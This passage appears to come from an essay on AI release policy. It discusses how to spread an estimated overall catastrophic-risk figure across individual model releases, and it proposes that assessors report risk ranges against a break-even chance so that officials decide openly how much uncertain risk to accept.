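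The objection about false precision is the hardest to answer. Amodei has estimated a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Nobody knows how to divide such a figure among individual releases. If 100 releases shared the risk equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 350, and the model in the example would fail the test by a factor of nearly 20. If almost all the risk were assigned to one later model, the other 99 would pass.

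Assessors could avoid much of this false precision by starting from the break-even chance. In the example, they would only need to say whether the risk was likely to be above 1 in 6,500, below 1 in 20,000 or in between, and what evidence would change their minds. If their plausible range covered all three possibilities, they should report that the calculation could not be used to decide whether to approve the release, and officials would have to decide openly how much unmeasured risk to accept.
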